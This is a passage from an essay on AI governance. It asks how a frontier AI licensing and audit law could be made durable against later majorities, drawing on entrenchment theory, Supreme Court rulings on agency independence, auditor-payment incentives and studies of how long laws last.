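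Thomas Paine, in *Rights of Man* (1791), was less demanding. He was answering the British politician Edmund Burke, who had quoted a declaration in which Parliament submitted itself and its posterity "for ever" to King William and Queen Mary. Paine accepted that old laws can bind the living, because people who could repeal a law and do not are consenting to it. But if a clause is declared unrepealable, its survival gives no reason to infer consent. A two-thirds rule has a milder form of this defect. If 55 of 100 members vote to repeal a law and fail, the law's survival hardly shows they agree with it.

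In *James Madison to Thomas Jefferson* (1790), Madison objected that if all laws lapsed together, nobody's property would be secure, and that some debts, such as those incurred to repel an invasion, also benefit people not yet born. His best argument was that majority rule itself rests on convenience rather than natural law. A society could require more than a majority if it preferred, and people born later accept either rule only tacitly. Anyone who rejects a two-thirds rule because the living never agreed to it must therefore explain why majority rule is different. But Madison was describing a threshold in a society's fundamental constitution, not one that a bare majority writes into its own statute.

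Jefferson's arithmetic also matters little in most disputes about AI law. If a legislature passed the Example Act in 2027 and a hostile majority took over in 2029, nearly all the voters of 2027 would still be alive. In an 1824 letter to the English reformer John Cartwright, Jefferson repeated that a generation may bind itself while its majority lives. His principle would therefore permit a two-thirds rule for up to 19 years, which is a very long time in AI, or for longer with modern life expectancy.

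### Disagreement among the living

Jeremy Waldron's objection applies even when the people who entrenched a law are still alive. In *Law and Disagreement* (1999), he starts from the fact that people disagree in good faith about justice and rights, and will go on disagreeing. When one majority replaces another, some people have changed their minds and some seats have changed hands. That gives no reason to treat the earlier opinion as what the community really thinks, or to give the past majority a better claim to rule than the present one.

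Majority voting is also attractive because it gives every member's vote the same weight. If repeal requires 67 of 100 votes, 34 members who want to keep a law can block 66 who want to repeal it. Each vote to keep the law then counts about twice as much as a vote to repeal it, even though the 66 may have seen evidence that nobody had when the law passed.

Eisgruber (2002), in *Democracy and Disagreement*, objects that Waldron underestimates how complex the institutions of self-government are. He begins with Thomas Hobbes, who thought a single absolute sovereign could settle any dispute. If so, the need to settle disagreements does not by itself favor majority rule. This is a fair limit on Waldron's argument, but equal votes still seem the natural starting point in a democracy, and supporters of a two-thirds rule must justify departing from them.

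### Ulysses and the reply from precommitment

Precommitment means restricting one's own future choices to avoid a mistake one expects to make. The standard example is Ulysses, who wanted to hear the Sirens' song but knew it would lure him to his death. He had his crew tie him to the mast and told them to ignore any later order to release him. Being tied up restricted his choices, but it let him hear the song and live.

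Writers have applied the story to politics for centuries. In *Ulysses Unbound* (2000), the political theorist Jon Elster quotes the philosopher Baruch Spinoza, who compared a king's fundamental laws to Ulysses' first order. Elster made a similar comparison in *Ulysses and the Sirens* (1979), suggesting that regular elections could be the electorate's way of protecting itself from its own impulsiveness. On this view, a legislature that entrenched AI licensing would protect the public at times when excitement about a new product, or fear of a foreign rival, made the risks easy to forget.

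Waldron replies that the analogy doesn't hold because Ulysses is one person whose judgment fails for a known reason. Kis (2009), in *Constitutional Precommitment Revisited*, calls this a cognitive asymmetry because Ulysses is lucid when he gives the first order and bewitched when he gives the second. Members who vote to repeal the Example Act may be lucid. They may have read the same safety reports as the members who passed it and judged the danger to be smaller, so treating them as bewitched assumes that the law's supporters are right.

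Waldron also points out that Ulysses's crew had exact instructions, while judges who enforce a constitution have to interpret vague principles. This is a problem for AI law because the compute threshold is the most exact instruction in the Example Act but the least suitable for entrenchment. If a majority entrenched a broad duty instead, it would limit its successors and also transfer power to judges and officials.

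Elster later retracted his claim about elections, and *Ulysses Rebound* (Rothwell 2025) quotes him: "Obviously, no electorate ever did anything of the kind." He came to think that constitutions "may bind others" rather than the people who write them, and that they may not be able to bind anyone. Hungary's cardinal laws illustrate the first problem, since they did little to restrain Fidesz itself.

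Rothwell thinks Elster was wrong to assume that a real commitment must be self-imposed. She argues that people are often committed by things they did not choose, so a constitution might commit later generations too. She may be right about what commitment is, but that does not show that a particular majority is entitled to commit later generations.

Pelc (2026) asks how the shipmates know "which Ulysses to trust". In the story they have good evidence, because Ulysses warned them in advance and everyone knows what the Sirens do. An official or judge who faces an old majority for licensing and a new one against it has no comparable evidence of which majority to trust. Waiting is probably the best available substitute, because if the new majority still wants repeal a year later, a passing panic is a less likely explanation.

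### Rules that make choice possible

Holmes (1988), in *Precommitment and the Paradox of Democracy*, answers the democratic objection without assuming that anyone is irrational. A group cannot decide anything until it has agreed on how to decide. If the voting rules were open to challenge at every meeting, the losing side would challenge them each time and nothing would be settled. A rule that is hard to change can therefore enable later majorities to make decisions they otherwise could not.

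According to Kis, Waldron answers that agreeing on a procedure differs from precommitment because the procedure does not exclude any particular decision. This distinction limits how far Holmes's argument supports entrenching AI licensing. A fixed election date lets the next majority choose any policy, while the fifth clause is meant to stop it from repealing the other four.

González-Ricoy (2013), in *A Twofold Account of the Democratic Status of Constitutional Rights*, sorts rights by whether they are part of democracy itself. Political rights, such as the right to vote and freedom of speech, are part of what makes a government democratic, whoever adopted them. If a people voted for a dictatorship, the vote would not make it democratic. Other rights, such as environmental or privacy rights, are not part of democracy itself, so entrenching them is democratic only if people adopted them democratically.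 Preconditions that democracy may need in order to work, such as schooling and freedom from arbitrary arrest, fall between these two groups, and their status is disputed.

AI safeguards can be sorted in much the same way.

| Safeguard | Does it protect later majorities' power to choose? |
|---|---|
| Ban on officials using AI to falsify votes or identify and punish critics | Yes, directly |
| Right of AI company employees to warn the public about a dangerous model | Mostly, because voters need the information |
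| Public register and published audits | Partly, though their exact form is a matter of policy |
| License for training runs above 10^26 operations | Mostly no: it fixes one way of reducing risk |
| Audits every year rather than every third year | No |

Supporters of licensing could object that a large enough catastrophe would end democracy, so licensing protects every later choice. That is true in the most extreme cases, but the same argument applies to pandemic preparedness, nuclear deterrence and much of foreign policy, and entrenching all of them would leave later majorities little of importance to decide. Licensing looks more like an environmental right, so its claim to protection depends heavily on how people adopted it.

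### Supermajorities and political entrenchment

Kis argues that people can have good reason to bind themselves even if nobody's judgment is impaired, as long as one procedure is more likely than another to produce correct decisions. He notes that Waldron's objections would otherwise count against elected legislatures too, since representatives are a tiny minority of citizens and use their own judgment. To use this argument, supporters of the fifth clause would have to show that a two-thirds vote separates good repeals from bad ones better than a simple majority does.

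The American law professors John McGinnis and Michael Rappaport have tried to show something close to this for constitutional rules. They argue that a supermajority requirement tends to improve a rule because supporters must win votes outside their own party, and because drafters who know the rule will be hard to change must consider how it would affect them if they lost power. Their "Symmetric Entrenchment" (2003), a reply to Posner and Vermeule, defends entrenching a law only if passing it required as large a majority as repealing it will. The Daily Economy's *The Constitutional Wisdom of Presidential Term Limits* also relies on this symmetry, and compares such rules to setting an alarm clock. The comparison has the weakness Elster identified, since people usually set alarms for themselves, while an entrenched law also binds people who had no part in passing it.

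Symmetry would rule out the Example Act's fifth clause unless 67 members had approved it. The objection from unequal treatment would then be much weaker, because supporters and opponents would need the same number of votes. But broad agreement in 2027 is poor evidence that a technical standard will still make sense in 2037. McGinnis and Rappaport's argument works better for constitutional principles that change slowly than for a compute threshold.

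A majority can also protect its policies without changing the legislature's voting rules. *Political Entrenchment and Public Law*, by Levinson and Sachs, describes how parties try to make their victories "stay won" by passing laws that strengthen their allies or weaken their opponents. Some of these methods are familiar abuses, such as redrawing electoral districts to keep seats or restricting the right to vote. Courts generally leave other methods alone, such as admitting a new state that is likely to elect the party's senators or using immigration law to change who becomes a citizen.

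Supporters of AI licensing could try this by banning political spending by AI companies while leaving safety groups free to spend. Their opponents could cut public funding for the university departments that study AI risk. In the United States, the First Amendment would probably stop the ban, but the funding cut would be easy to defend as a way to save money. Levinson and Sachs find only an uneasy case for treating these alternatives more leniently than formal entrenchment. The alternatives can even be worse. A two-thirds rule for the Example Act would affect only that law and be visible in its text, whereas a spending ban would also weaken the companies in debates about tax and labor law, and voters might never connect it with licensing.

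### Irreversible harm and changing knowledge

Jefferson's idea of a usufruct also limits the living, because someone with a usufruct may pick an orchard's apples but not cut down its trees. Jefferson objected to long debts because they let one generation consume what belonged to the next, and Madison hoped the principle would be "a salutary curb" on unfair burdens of that kind. A majority that repeals a license requirement may impose such a burden if a developer then releases a model that nobody can withdraw. The dead-hand objection therefore counts against reckless repeal as well as entrenchment.

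Changing knowledge is a reason to leave later majorities free to change the law, as Posner and Vermeule's critics argued. The two considerations often apply to the same clause, so the following illustration combines them in one calculation, using invented numbers. Let q be the chance that a future repeal would be a mistake, H the harm from a mistaken repeal, and C the harm from keeping a bad law. Assume that the later majority will repeal the law unless an entrenching rule stops it.

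- If the law is not entrenched, the expected loss is qH, because the repeal goes ahead and may be a mistake.
- If the law is entrenched, the expected loss is (1 − q)C, because the law stays in force and may be a bad one.

Binding has the lower expected loss when qH exceeds (1 − q)C, or equivalently when q exceeds C/(H + C). With H = 10 and C = 3, that threshold is 3/13, or about 0.23. If there is a 40 percent chance that repeal would be a mistake, the expected loss is 4 if the law is left unprotected and 1.8 if it is binding. At 10 percent, the losses are 1 and 2.7, so the legislature should leave its successors free to repeal the law.

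Frederick Schauer, an American legal theorist, describes a similar comparison between the harm of empowering bad officials and the harm of disabling good ones. The formula makes the comparison explicit but does not determine the values, and people disagree most about H. C is 3 throughout the table.

| Harm of a mistaken repeal (H) | Break-even value of q |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.75 |
| 10 | 0.23 |
| 100 | 0.03 |

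Three legislators could agree that q is 0.2 and still disagree about entrenchment. One who thinks H is 1 would firmly oppose it, one who thinks H is 10 would narrowly oppose it, and one who thinks H is 100 would support it. Averaging over the possible values of H does not settle the disagreement, because an unlikely case can contribute most of the average. Someone who is 90 percent sure that H is 1, but gives a 10 percent chance to 100, has an average H of 10.9 and a break-even value of about 0.22. Some people will call it prudent to give the unlikely case that much weight, and others will say that a speculative disaster should not deprive a majority of its vote.

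The other two numbers, q and C, are also open to dispute. Legislators who have just passed a law will naturally think repealing it would be a mistake, so they are likely to overestimate q. C grows the longer a bad rule stays in force. If a bad rule does 0.5 units of harm a year, C is 3 after six years but 10 after twenty, which raises the break-even value of q from 0.23 to 0.5 when H is 10. At the same time, q may fall as the law becomes outdated. Binding could therefore make sense for the first few years of a licensing law but not later.

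### Delay, a second vote and published reasons

Waldron himself suggests delay as a compromise. He argues that outbreaks of hysteria are short, so a delaying procedure could deal with them while leaving the final decision to a majority. Elster also lists delay among the ways people bind themselves, in *Ulysses Revisited*, the first chapter of *Ulysses Unbound*.

Suppose the legislature had to pass any repeal of the Example Act twice, a year apart, by simple majority. Using the same invented numbers, the delay causes a loss of 0.5 if repeal is justified, because the bad rule lasts one more year. If the extra year reveals half of the mistaken repeals in time to stop them, the delay prevents an average loss of 5 whenever repeal would be a mistake. Delay is then worthwhile when q is above about 0.09, much less than the 0.23 needed for full binding. But if the second vote stops only one mistaken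 repeal in twenty, q must be above 0.5. The case for delay therefore depends on how much legislators would learn in the extra year.

Italy uses a rule of this kind for constitutional amendments, which each chamber must pass twice, at least three months apart. Sweden requires an election between the two votes, and a simple majority is normally enough both times. The election lets voters remove members who supported the amendment, which meets part of the democratic objection. The interval can still be short. The Swedish parliament approved an amendment allowing limits on terrorist groups' freedom of association before the September 2022 election, and again that November.

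A Swedish-style rule would have delayed the replacement of Colorado's AI Act, which the legislature passed thirteen days after the bill was introduced. The first vote would have taken place in May 2026 and the second no earlier than January 2027. The old duties would have begun on June 30 unless a separate postponement or the court order had prevented it. Lawmakers might then have had six months of evidence about costs and benefits, but companies would have spent those months complying with a law that nearly every legislator wanted to replace.

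A delay between the two votes would not stop a hostile government from undermining the law in the meantime. The rule should also apply only to changes that weaken the law, as in Proposition 24. This would make the Example Act harder to repeal than to pass, which can be justified because a later legislature can lift an unnecessary license requirement but may be unable to undo the harm from a mistaken repeal.

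A delaying rule in an ordinary statute would be as easy to repeal as the fifth clause, so it too would need the backing of a constitution or a voter initiative. It should be easier to adopt than a two-thirds rule, because its opponents would give up less. *Institutional Commitments and Democracy* (Sánchez-Cuenca, 1997) identifies a general trade-off in which commitments become less feasible as they become more credible.

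A duty to publish reasons is weaker still. Before voting to repeal the Example Act, the legislature could be required to publish which risks it believes have fallen, what evidence it relied on, and what would replace the audits. Britain's Human Rights Act 1998 imposes a similar duty on a minister introducing a bill, who must state either that the bill is compatible with certain rights or that the government wishes to proceed even though the minister cannot say so. The government made the second statement for its bill to send asylum seekers to Rwanda, which Parliament passed in 2024.

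The duty did not stop the Rwanda bill, but it made the government acknowledge the problem before Parliament voted. For an AI law, a published statement would also let later legislators check the reasons given for repeal. If the repealers wrote that no model could help an amateur make a biological weapon, and a test the following year showed otherwise, their successors could point to the false claim. A majority could still fill the statement with empty phrases, and courts would probably not judge whether the reasons were good. An independent body could publish its own assessment, as budget offices do for the cost of bills, but a hostile majority might try to control who sits on that body.

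## Agencies and auditors placed outside the majority's daily control

A majority that leaves the Example Act in force can still choose the people who carry it out. Lawmakers who foresee this sometimes insulate an agency by making it harder for elected politicians to dismiss or replace its officials or cut its funding. They can also assign some of the work to private auditors, whom no politician appoints. In June 2026 the US Supreme Court struck down the strongest of these protections for most federal agencies, so lawmakers now have to rely more on the remaining ones.

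### Why politicians give up control

In a 1987 article, Mathew McCubbins, Roger Noll and Barry Weingast argued that American politicians control agencies largely through the procedures they impose at the start. Setting procedures takes less effort than watching an agency and correcting it when it strays, which may require a new law. A statute can specify who must receive notice of a decision, who may present evidence and who has to prove what, so that the agency keeps favoring the groups its creators wanted to protect. The three scholars called this stacking the deck. The Example Act's license requirement favors caution in the same way.

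Their 1989 article explains why a legislature often cannot undo an agency's departure from the compromise behind a law. Suppose the House wants AI licensing enforced at a strictness of 4 out of 10, the Senate wants 8, and they compromise on 6. A new agency head then enforces the law at 4. The Senate would like to restore the compromise, but the House now has what it wanted and blocks the bill. An official can move enforcement anywhere between 4 and 8 without provoking a new law, because every change within that range benefits one chamber, which will block a reversal. Legislators therefore have to build in their protection before the agency starts work.

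Terry Moe, a political scientist, put more weight on elections. In "The Politics of Bureaucratic Structure" (1989), he pointed out that a majority does not own the public authority it creates, so its opponents may inherit it. A majority that fears losing may prefer an agency that nobody can easily direct, even though this also limits its own control. It may also write detailed rules and deadlines that make the agency clumsy.

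Opponents also help design the agency, and some of them want it to fail. One of Moe's examples is the Consumer Product Safety Commission, which Congress created in 1972. Consumer groups got an independent commission, but the law also required the commission to invite outside groups to draft its safety standards, which slowed it down. The same could happen to a federal Example Act, because the Republican senators whose votes it would need in the next Congress could ask for changes to the agency in return.

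### The tools, and how they worked at one commission

Legislatures usually insulate an agency from the majority's daily control with fixed terms, protection against removal without cause, party balance and separate funding. Congress gave the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) the first three in 1914. Its five commissioners served staggered seven-year terms, no more than three could belong to one party, and the president could remove them only for "inefficiency, neglect of duty, or malfeasance in office."

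These rules support one another. Staggered terms stop a new president from filling every seat at once, but only if the president cannot fire the people already there. Party balance lets some commissioners from the minority party see the commission's files and publish dissents. Even so, the protection was modest. In January 2025 the FTC had three Democrats and two Republicans. President Trump named a sitting member as the new chair, and the old chair, Lina Khan, resigned her seat a few weeks later, as is customary. He then needed the Senate to confirm only one replacement to have a Republican majority without firing anyone.

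### Trump v. Slaughter

In March 2025, President Trump fired the two remaining Democrats on the Federal Trade Commission, Rebecca Slaughter and Alvaro Bedoya, telling them that their service was inconsistent with his administration's priorities. He did not claim that they had done anything the statute lists as grounds for removal. Slaughter sued and won in the district court, but the Supreme Court ruled against her 6–3 in *Trump v. Slaughter* on June 29, 2026.

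Chief Justice John Roberts's opinion reasons as follows:

1. The Constitution gives the executive power to one president. Nobody can execute all the laws alone, so the president needs subordinates, and must be able to remove them to remain responsible for what they do.
2. The first Congress accepted this in 1789, and the Court confirmed it in *Myers v. United States* (1926), a case about a postmaster.
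3. *Humphrey's Executor v. United States* (1935), which upheld the FTC's protection, assumed that the commission exercised no executive power. Later decisions classed its kinds of work as executive.
4. The FTC makes binding rules, investigates and judges companies, and sues them, under some 80 statutes. Its commissioners are therefore the president's subordinates, and the president may fire them at will.

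The Court overruled what was left of *Humphrey's Executor*. Its argument that presidential control makes agencies accountable to voters has some force for AI licensing. If an agency licensed a dangerous model, or refused a safe one out of spite, voters would know to blame the president. But voters choose a president on many issues at once, and most licensing decisions would be too technical to attract their attention.

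Justice Sonia Sotomayor, writing for the three dissenters, argued that accountability to the president is only one constitutional value, alongside stability and impartial administration. Congress and more than a dozen presidents had relied on *Humphrey's Executor* to build dozens of agencies. She also explained that the other tools fail without removal protection, because a president can defeat a party-balance rule by firing everyone from the other party and can cut a long term short. She noted that the FTC had only two commissioners left. Her list of agencies likely to lose their independence includes the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which licenses power plants and is probably the existing agency most similar to the Example Act's.

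Justice Neil Gorsuch agreed with the majority but worried about the result. Congress had given these agencies power to write rules and decide disputes, apparently assuming that presidents would not control them. Gorsuch called this a ratchet, because Congress can hand over power by a simple majority but needs a veto-proof majority to take it back from a president who has every reason to veto the bill. Congress would run the same risk with a federal licensing agency if a president began to use licenses to reward friends.

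### Why the Federal Reserve was different

On the same day, the Court ruled five to four in *Trump v. Cook* (2026) that Lisa Cook, a member of the Federal Reserve's Board of Governors, could stay in office for now. Her term runs until 2038, and the law allows her removal only "for cause". President Trump had tried to fire her in August 2025 after another official accused her of mortgage fraud. The Court held that she was entitled to an explanation of the evidence, a way to respond and a deadline for doing so, and that a social media post demanding her resignation did not meet these requirements. The president may try again after giving her a hearing, and the courts can then review his reasons.

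Roberts wrote both opinions, and only he and Justice Brett Kavanaugh were in both majorities. They distinguished the two bodies by their history. The First Bank of the United States, chartered in 1791, and the Second Bank, chartered in 1816, influenced the money supply, and private shareholders chose all or most of their directors. The Court saw the Federal Reserve as continuing that tradition. Kavanaugh also feared that doubt about the Fed's independence could destabilize the economy.

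Justice Clarence Thomas objected to the historical argument because the early banks did not regulate anyone, while the Federal Reserve does. The majority replied that the tradition need not stay fixed. That reply might have helped the FTC too if an independent trade commission had existed in 1791. The law firm Jones Day (2026) notes that it remains unclear how much executive power the Federal Reserve can exercise while its governors keep their protection.

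An AI agency has no founding-era predecessor. Congress also could not simply assign AI licensing to the Federal Reserve, because a footnote in *Cook* specifies that the decision does not approve any new regulatory powers only loosely connected with monetary policy.

### What a federal licensing agency could still have

Granting, refusing and withdrawing licenses is executive work under the Court's definition, so the president could dismiss the heads of the Example Act's agency at will. The other tools remain available in a weaker form.

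| Tool | Position for a federal licensing agency after June 2026 |
|---|---|
| Fixed terms | Allowed, but they set only the longest time an official may serve |
| For-cause protection | Invalid for the agency's heads, unsettled for lower officials |
| Party balance | No protection for members the president wants to fire |
| Separate funding | Allowed if a law names the source and the purpose |

If Congress wrote for-cause protection into the Act anyway, a court would probably strike that clause and leave the rest in force, as the Supreme Court has done in earlier cases. The president would then control a licensing agency that Congress had designed to be independent. Legislators who would prefer no agency to one under presidential control would need to say so in the statute.

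The Act could also require a quorum of three members to grant licenses. A president who fired too many members would then stop all approvals until the Senate confirmed replacements. The National Labor Relations Board lost its quorum when Trump fired one of its members, and it could not decide cases for most of 2025. Without a quorum, the agency also could not withdraw licenses, so the rule would protect the public better from new models than from existing ones.

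A duty to explain dismissals would probably offer less protection. Since 2022, presidents have had to give Congress 30 days' notice and detailed reasons before removing an inspector general, an official who investigates waste and misconduct inside an agency. Trump dismissed more than a dozen inspectors general in January 2025 without doing so. A judge later found the dismissals unlawful but did not reinstate anyone.

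Lower officials have more influence than their rank suggests because they read the applications. *Slaughter* does not directly address them, but Jones Day thinks it makes it possible to argue that the president may remove them too. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) quotes Gillian Metzger, a Columbia law professor, who called the opinion's language "extraordinarily broad" and noted that it made no exception for civil service protections. Presidents can also weaken those protections by reclassifying jobs. Gorsuch cites a 2026 rule that stripped "tens of thousands" of additional positions of most of the usual protection against dismissal.

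Bodies that do not execute the law are the most promising option. The Supreme Court left room for offices that assist Congress and whose powers are "of an investigative and informative nature." The obvious model is the Government Accountability Office, which has audited federal spending for Congress since 1921. The president cannot dismiss its head, who serves a 15-year term.

Congress could have a similar office carry out the second and third clauses of the Example Act by keeping the register, examining developers and publishing its findings. The office could not also issue licenses, because the Supreme Court held in *Bowsher v. Synar* (1986) that an official whom Congress can remove may not exercise executive power. Even a power to demand records from private companies might prompt a lawsuit. A hostile majority in Congress could also cut the office's budget every year.

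### State agencies

*Slaughter* interprets Article II of the US Constitution, which concerns the president, so it does not govern how states organize their own executives. The opinion describes how most early state constitutions made governors act through councils, a model the federal framers considered and rejected.

Under California's constitution, the governor appoints the five members of the Public Utilities Commission to staggered six-year terms but cannot dismiss them. Only the legislature can do that, by a two-thirds vote of each house, for incompetence, neglect of duty or corruption. A state AI commission with the same protection would be more secure than any that Congress can now create. The protection would have to be in the state constitution, because a later legislature could repeal an ordinary statute.

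Legislatures also insulate agencies to keep them out of particular opponents' control. In December 2024, Republican legislators in North Carolina, who were about to lose their veto-proof majority, transferred control of the state elections board from the Democratic governor to the state auditor, an office a Republican had just won. If a legislature moves AI licensing to a friendly official in this way, the next majority will probably move it again.

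### Money outside the yearly budget

An agency that does not depend on yearly appropriations is harder to defund. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, which Congress created in 2010, gets its money from the Federal Reserve, in the amount its director considers reasonably necessary, up to a cap. Lenders argued that this violated the constitutional rule that federal money be spent only under an appropriation made by law.

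The Supreme Court rejected the argument seven to two in *CFPB v. CFSA* (2024). Thomas's majority opinion held that an appropriation is a law that authorizes spending from a stated source for stated purposes. It need not be annual. The Example Act could therefore fund its agency permanently from license fees.

But the bureau's later history shows that separate funding offers little protection without an independent director. The provision that protected the bureau from hostile legislators also let its director decide how much money to request, up to a cap. The Court made the director removable at will in 2020. In February 2025 Trump's acting director, Russell Vought, who wanted to shrink the bureau's budget, told the Federal Reserve that it needed no money for the next quarter. In July, Congress used budget reconciliation to cut the funding cap by nearly half.

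The Example Act could avoid that mistake by setting a fixed sum, adjusted for inflation, and requiring that it be paid every year whether or not the agency's head asked for it. A hostile head might still refuse to spend the money. If the fees came from ten or so developers, the agency would lose income whenever it withdrew a license, so a separate reserve would help.

### How often do American agencies end?

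Political scientists long believed that government agencies almost never disappear. Herbert Kaufman (1976) found that 148 (85 percent) of 175 federal organizations that existed in 1923 were still there in 1973. His method missed every agency created and abolished between those two dates.

David Lewis corrected for this in "The Politics of Agency Termination" (2002). He followed US government agencies created between 1946 and 1997, leaving out bodies such as advisory commissions. He used event-history analysis, which estimates the risk that something will end in a given year if it has lasted until then. By 1997, 62 percent of the agencies had ended. One of the main causes was political turnover, which put an agency at greater risk once its opponents had gained power.

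In a 2004 article, Lewis found that agencies with features that limited presidential control lasted significantly longer than others. This supports Moe's view that worried majorities get something in return for giving up control.

Applying this result to AI requires some caution, because legislators may insulate the agencies they care about most, and those might have lasted longer anyway. Another body may take over an agency's work after it closes, and an agency can survive for decades while doing very little. The agencies Lewis studied also operated when for-cause protection was generally valid for commissions, an advantage a new federal AI agency would not have.

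### Private auditors

Private audit is a second way to put part of an AI law beyond the majority's daily control, as long as auditors only examine and report. A president cannot fire a private auditor, and a legislature does not set its budget. The Supreme Court has mentioned the Boy Scouts of America and Georgetown University as bodies that Congress chartered without giving them executive power. Private bodies may also advise an agency, and the Court has approved such arrangements where the agency keeps the final decision, most recently in *FCC v. Consumers' Research* (2025). A private auditor could tell the public that a developer had broken its promises but could not withdraw the developer's license.

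Illinois was the first state to require yearly independent audits of frontier developers by law, according to Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026) in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*. Governor JB Pritzker signed the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act (SB 315) in July 2026. The law takes effect on January 1, 2027, and the audits start a year later. They apply to frontier developers with more than $500 million in revenue in the preceding year (Latham & Watkins, 2026).

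MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight* points out that the delay gives people about a year and a half to build the expertise the audits will require. The delay also gives legislators time to change the law's most novel duty before it takes effect, as Colorado's legislature did when it postponed and then replaced its own AI Act.

The 2025 versions of two California bills proposed rules for AI auditors. Senator Jerry McNerney's SB 813 proposed that the state attorney general designate private bodies to certify developers' safety measures. A certified developer would gain a defense in some lawsuits over injuries its AI caused. Assembly member Rebecca Bauer-Kahan's AB 1405 proposed a public list that AI auditors would have to join before carrying out audits required by state law. The public could report misconduct by anyone on the list.

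The two bills give officials very different amounts of power. An official who only lists auditors shows developers which ones are in business and leaves others to judge their quality. An official who designates auditors can exclude incompetent ones, but a hostile official could instead exclude the strict ones, or approve nobody and leave developers with no one to hire. The FRONTIER Act has this weakness because its Under Secretary, whom the president could remove at will, would license the independent verification organizations. California's attorney general is at least elected separately from the governor.

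### Who pays the auditor?

Under the Illinois law, the developer chooses and pays its own auditor. The objection, familiar from accounting, is that auditors may be lenient with the companies that pay them. In 2000 the accounting firm Arthur Andersen earned about $25 million for auditing Enron, an energy company, and about $27 million for other services to it. Enron collapsed the next year after hiding large debts, and Andersen collapsed soon after.

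Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan (2013) ran an experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat to measure how much payment affects auditing. They studied 473 industrial plants that had to hire private auditors to measure their pollution. About half kept the usual system. For the rest, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central pool and had other engineers repeat some of the measurements. In the second year, these auditors also earned more for accurate readings.

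Under the usual system, auditors often reported pollution as just below the legal limit when it was actually above it. The new system made them about 80 percent less likely to falsely report a plant as compliant, and the plants then cut their pollution. Because the researchers changed several things at once, the experiment cannot isolate the effect of random assignment.

The Example Act could copy most of this. Developers would pay into a pool, and a lottery would assign each of them an auditor for three years. The developer could not dismiss the auditor, and the auditor could not sell the developer any other service. There may not be enough competent firms for a lottery by 2028. Checking the auditors' work would also be harder than in Gujarat, where a second engineer could measure the same chimney again. Two honest experts may disagree about whether a developer's safeguards against losing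 control of a model are adequate.

Auditors also need oversight. For American public companies, Congress gave that job in 2002 to the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which inspects accounting firms and collects fees from the companies they audit. The Securities and Exchange Commission appoints the board's members and can dismiss them, so the board is not very independent of the government. In 2025 the House passed a budget bill that would have abolished the board, but the board survived because the Senate parliamentarian ruled that reconciliation could not be used to abolish it.

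### Does insulation hand the law to industry?

Critics of insulated agencies worry that officials who no longer fear voters will listen to the companies they regulate instead. A frontier AI agency would be especially exposed to this kind of capture because developers know the technology best, pay much higher salaries and may later hire the agency's staff.

Salvador's licensing scheme copies the Federal Aviation Administration's approval of aircraft, which is an awkward model. The agency lets manufacturers' own employees do many of its checks. After two crashes of Boeing's 737 MAX killed 346 people in 2018 and 2019, investigators for the House transportation committee concluded that this arrangement had created conflicts of interest. The agency head's five-year term did not prevent them.

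Company support for a law can raise the same suspicion. OpenAI and Anthropic both backed the Illinois bill, according to the Daily Herald. They may have judged the risks serious, or wanted similar rules in every state. They may also have expected little burden from an audit that checks compliance rather than safety.

Presidential control does not solve capture, because companies can lobby a president too and then have only one person to persuade. Publication seems more useful. Outsiders would be more likely to notice favors if an agency had to publish its meetings with developers and its members' votes, and if its examiners could not join a license holder for two years after leaving. Given the salary gap, some experts would refuse the job because of that last rule.

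### Can an audit duty outlive a hostile regulator?

An audit duty can continue under a hostile regulator if it does not need the regulator's help. The statute should impose the duty directly on developers from a set date, so that nobody has to issue a rule before it begins. It should also let developers use any auditor who meets written conditions, so that an official cannot block audits by refusing to approve anyone.

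An audit law also needs an enforcer other than the regulator, and the Illinois law is weak on this point. Latham & Watkins report that only the state attorney general can enforce it, with penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Even the larger penalty is 0.6 percent of revenue for a company just over the $500 million threshold, and a much smaller share for the biggest developers. If an attorney general announced that they would ignore missing audits, a developer could skip one at little risk, though a later attorney general might still sue over it.

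Some American environmental laws let private citizens sue a polluter when the government does not. The Example Act could let any resident sue a license holder that does not file its audit report by March 31. Federal courts might dismiss such a suit, because they require a plaintiff to show a concrete injury, and a missing report may not count as one. Many state courts are less strict about who can sue.

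Citizen suits would make developers keep filing reports but would not ensure that the reports were accurate. If developers could choose their own auditors and the regulator stopped checking those auditors, a company could hire the most lenient firm and still file on time every year. The lottery and the fee pool would therefore also have to run without the regulator, perhaps under a court-appointed administrator paid from the pool.

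## Defaults, expiry dates and interests that make repeal costly

Most laws that outlast a change of government have neither an entrenching clause nor an independent agency to protect them. The new majority leaves them alone because it lacks the votes or the time, or because repeal would hurt people whose support it needs. Legislators who write an AI law can't control their successors' votes, but they can decide what happens if the licensing system stops working, and they have some influence over who would lose from repeal.

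### Which laws last

The best evidence comes from the US Congress. *Change, Continuity, and the Evolution of the Law* (Maltzman and Shipan, 2008) uses event-history analysis, the method Lewis applied to agencies, to study how long major laws passed since the 1950s lasted before Congress changed their original terms. Congress tended to amend a law sooner if it had passed it under divided government, when the president's party does not control both chambers. Ideological disagreement between the House and Senate at the time of passage also affected how long a law lasted. A likely reason is that a compromise leaves each side wanting something different, and the first side to win full control can change the law to suit itself.

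A federal AI law passed in 2027 or 2028 would have this handicap, because Democrats won both chambers in November 2026, by CNA's count, and will face a Republican president. But Maltzman and Shipan counted amendments that strengthened a law as well as those that weakened it. For frontier AI, an early amendment may be a good sign, since the compute threshold will need updating.

In "After Enactment" (2010), Christopher Berry, Barry Burden and William Howell followed federal domestic spending programs created between 1971 and 2003 and found that Congress often ended or restructured them. The risk depended on how much the current Congress differed from the one that had created the program. Programs became more likely to end as the party that held the majority at enactment lost seats.

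To see how such a risk builds up, suppose, with invented figures, that a program has a 4 percent chance of ending in any year while its founders hold power and an 8 percent chance while their opponents do. Its chance of lasting ten years is 66 percent if the founders govern throughout, 56 percent if their opponents govern for four of those years, and 43 percent if their opponents govern for all ten.

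Jordan Ragusa and Nathaniel Birkhead found in *Congress in Reverse* (2020) that outright repeals were most common when a party had just won back Congress after a long time in the minority and its members agreed on the issue. A law is therefore at greater risk from a party that has used years in opposition to agree on what to do about it than from one that merely dislikes it.

These studies find patterns but can't prove what causes them, since Congress may write different kinds of laws under different political conditions. In a later grant summary, reproduced on Grantome, Maltzman and Shipan wrote that scholars and lawmakers had "little understanding as to why some laws last" while Congress soon kills or rewrites others.

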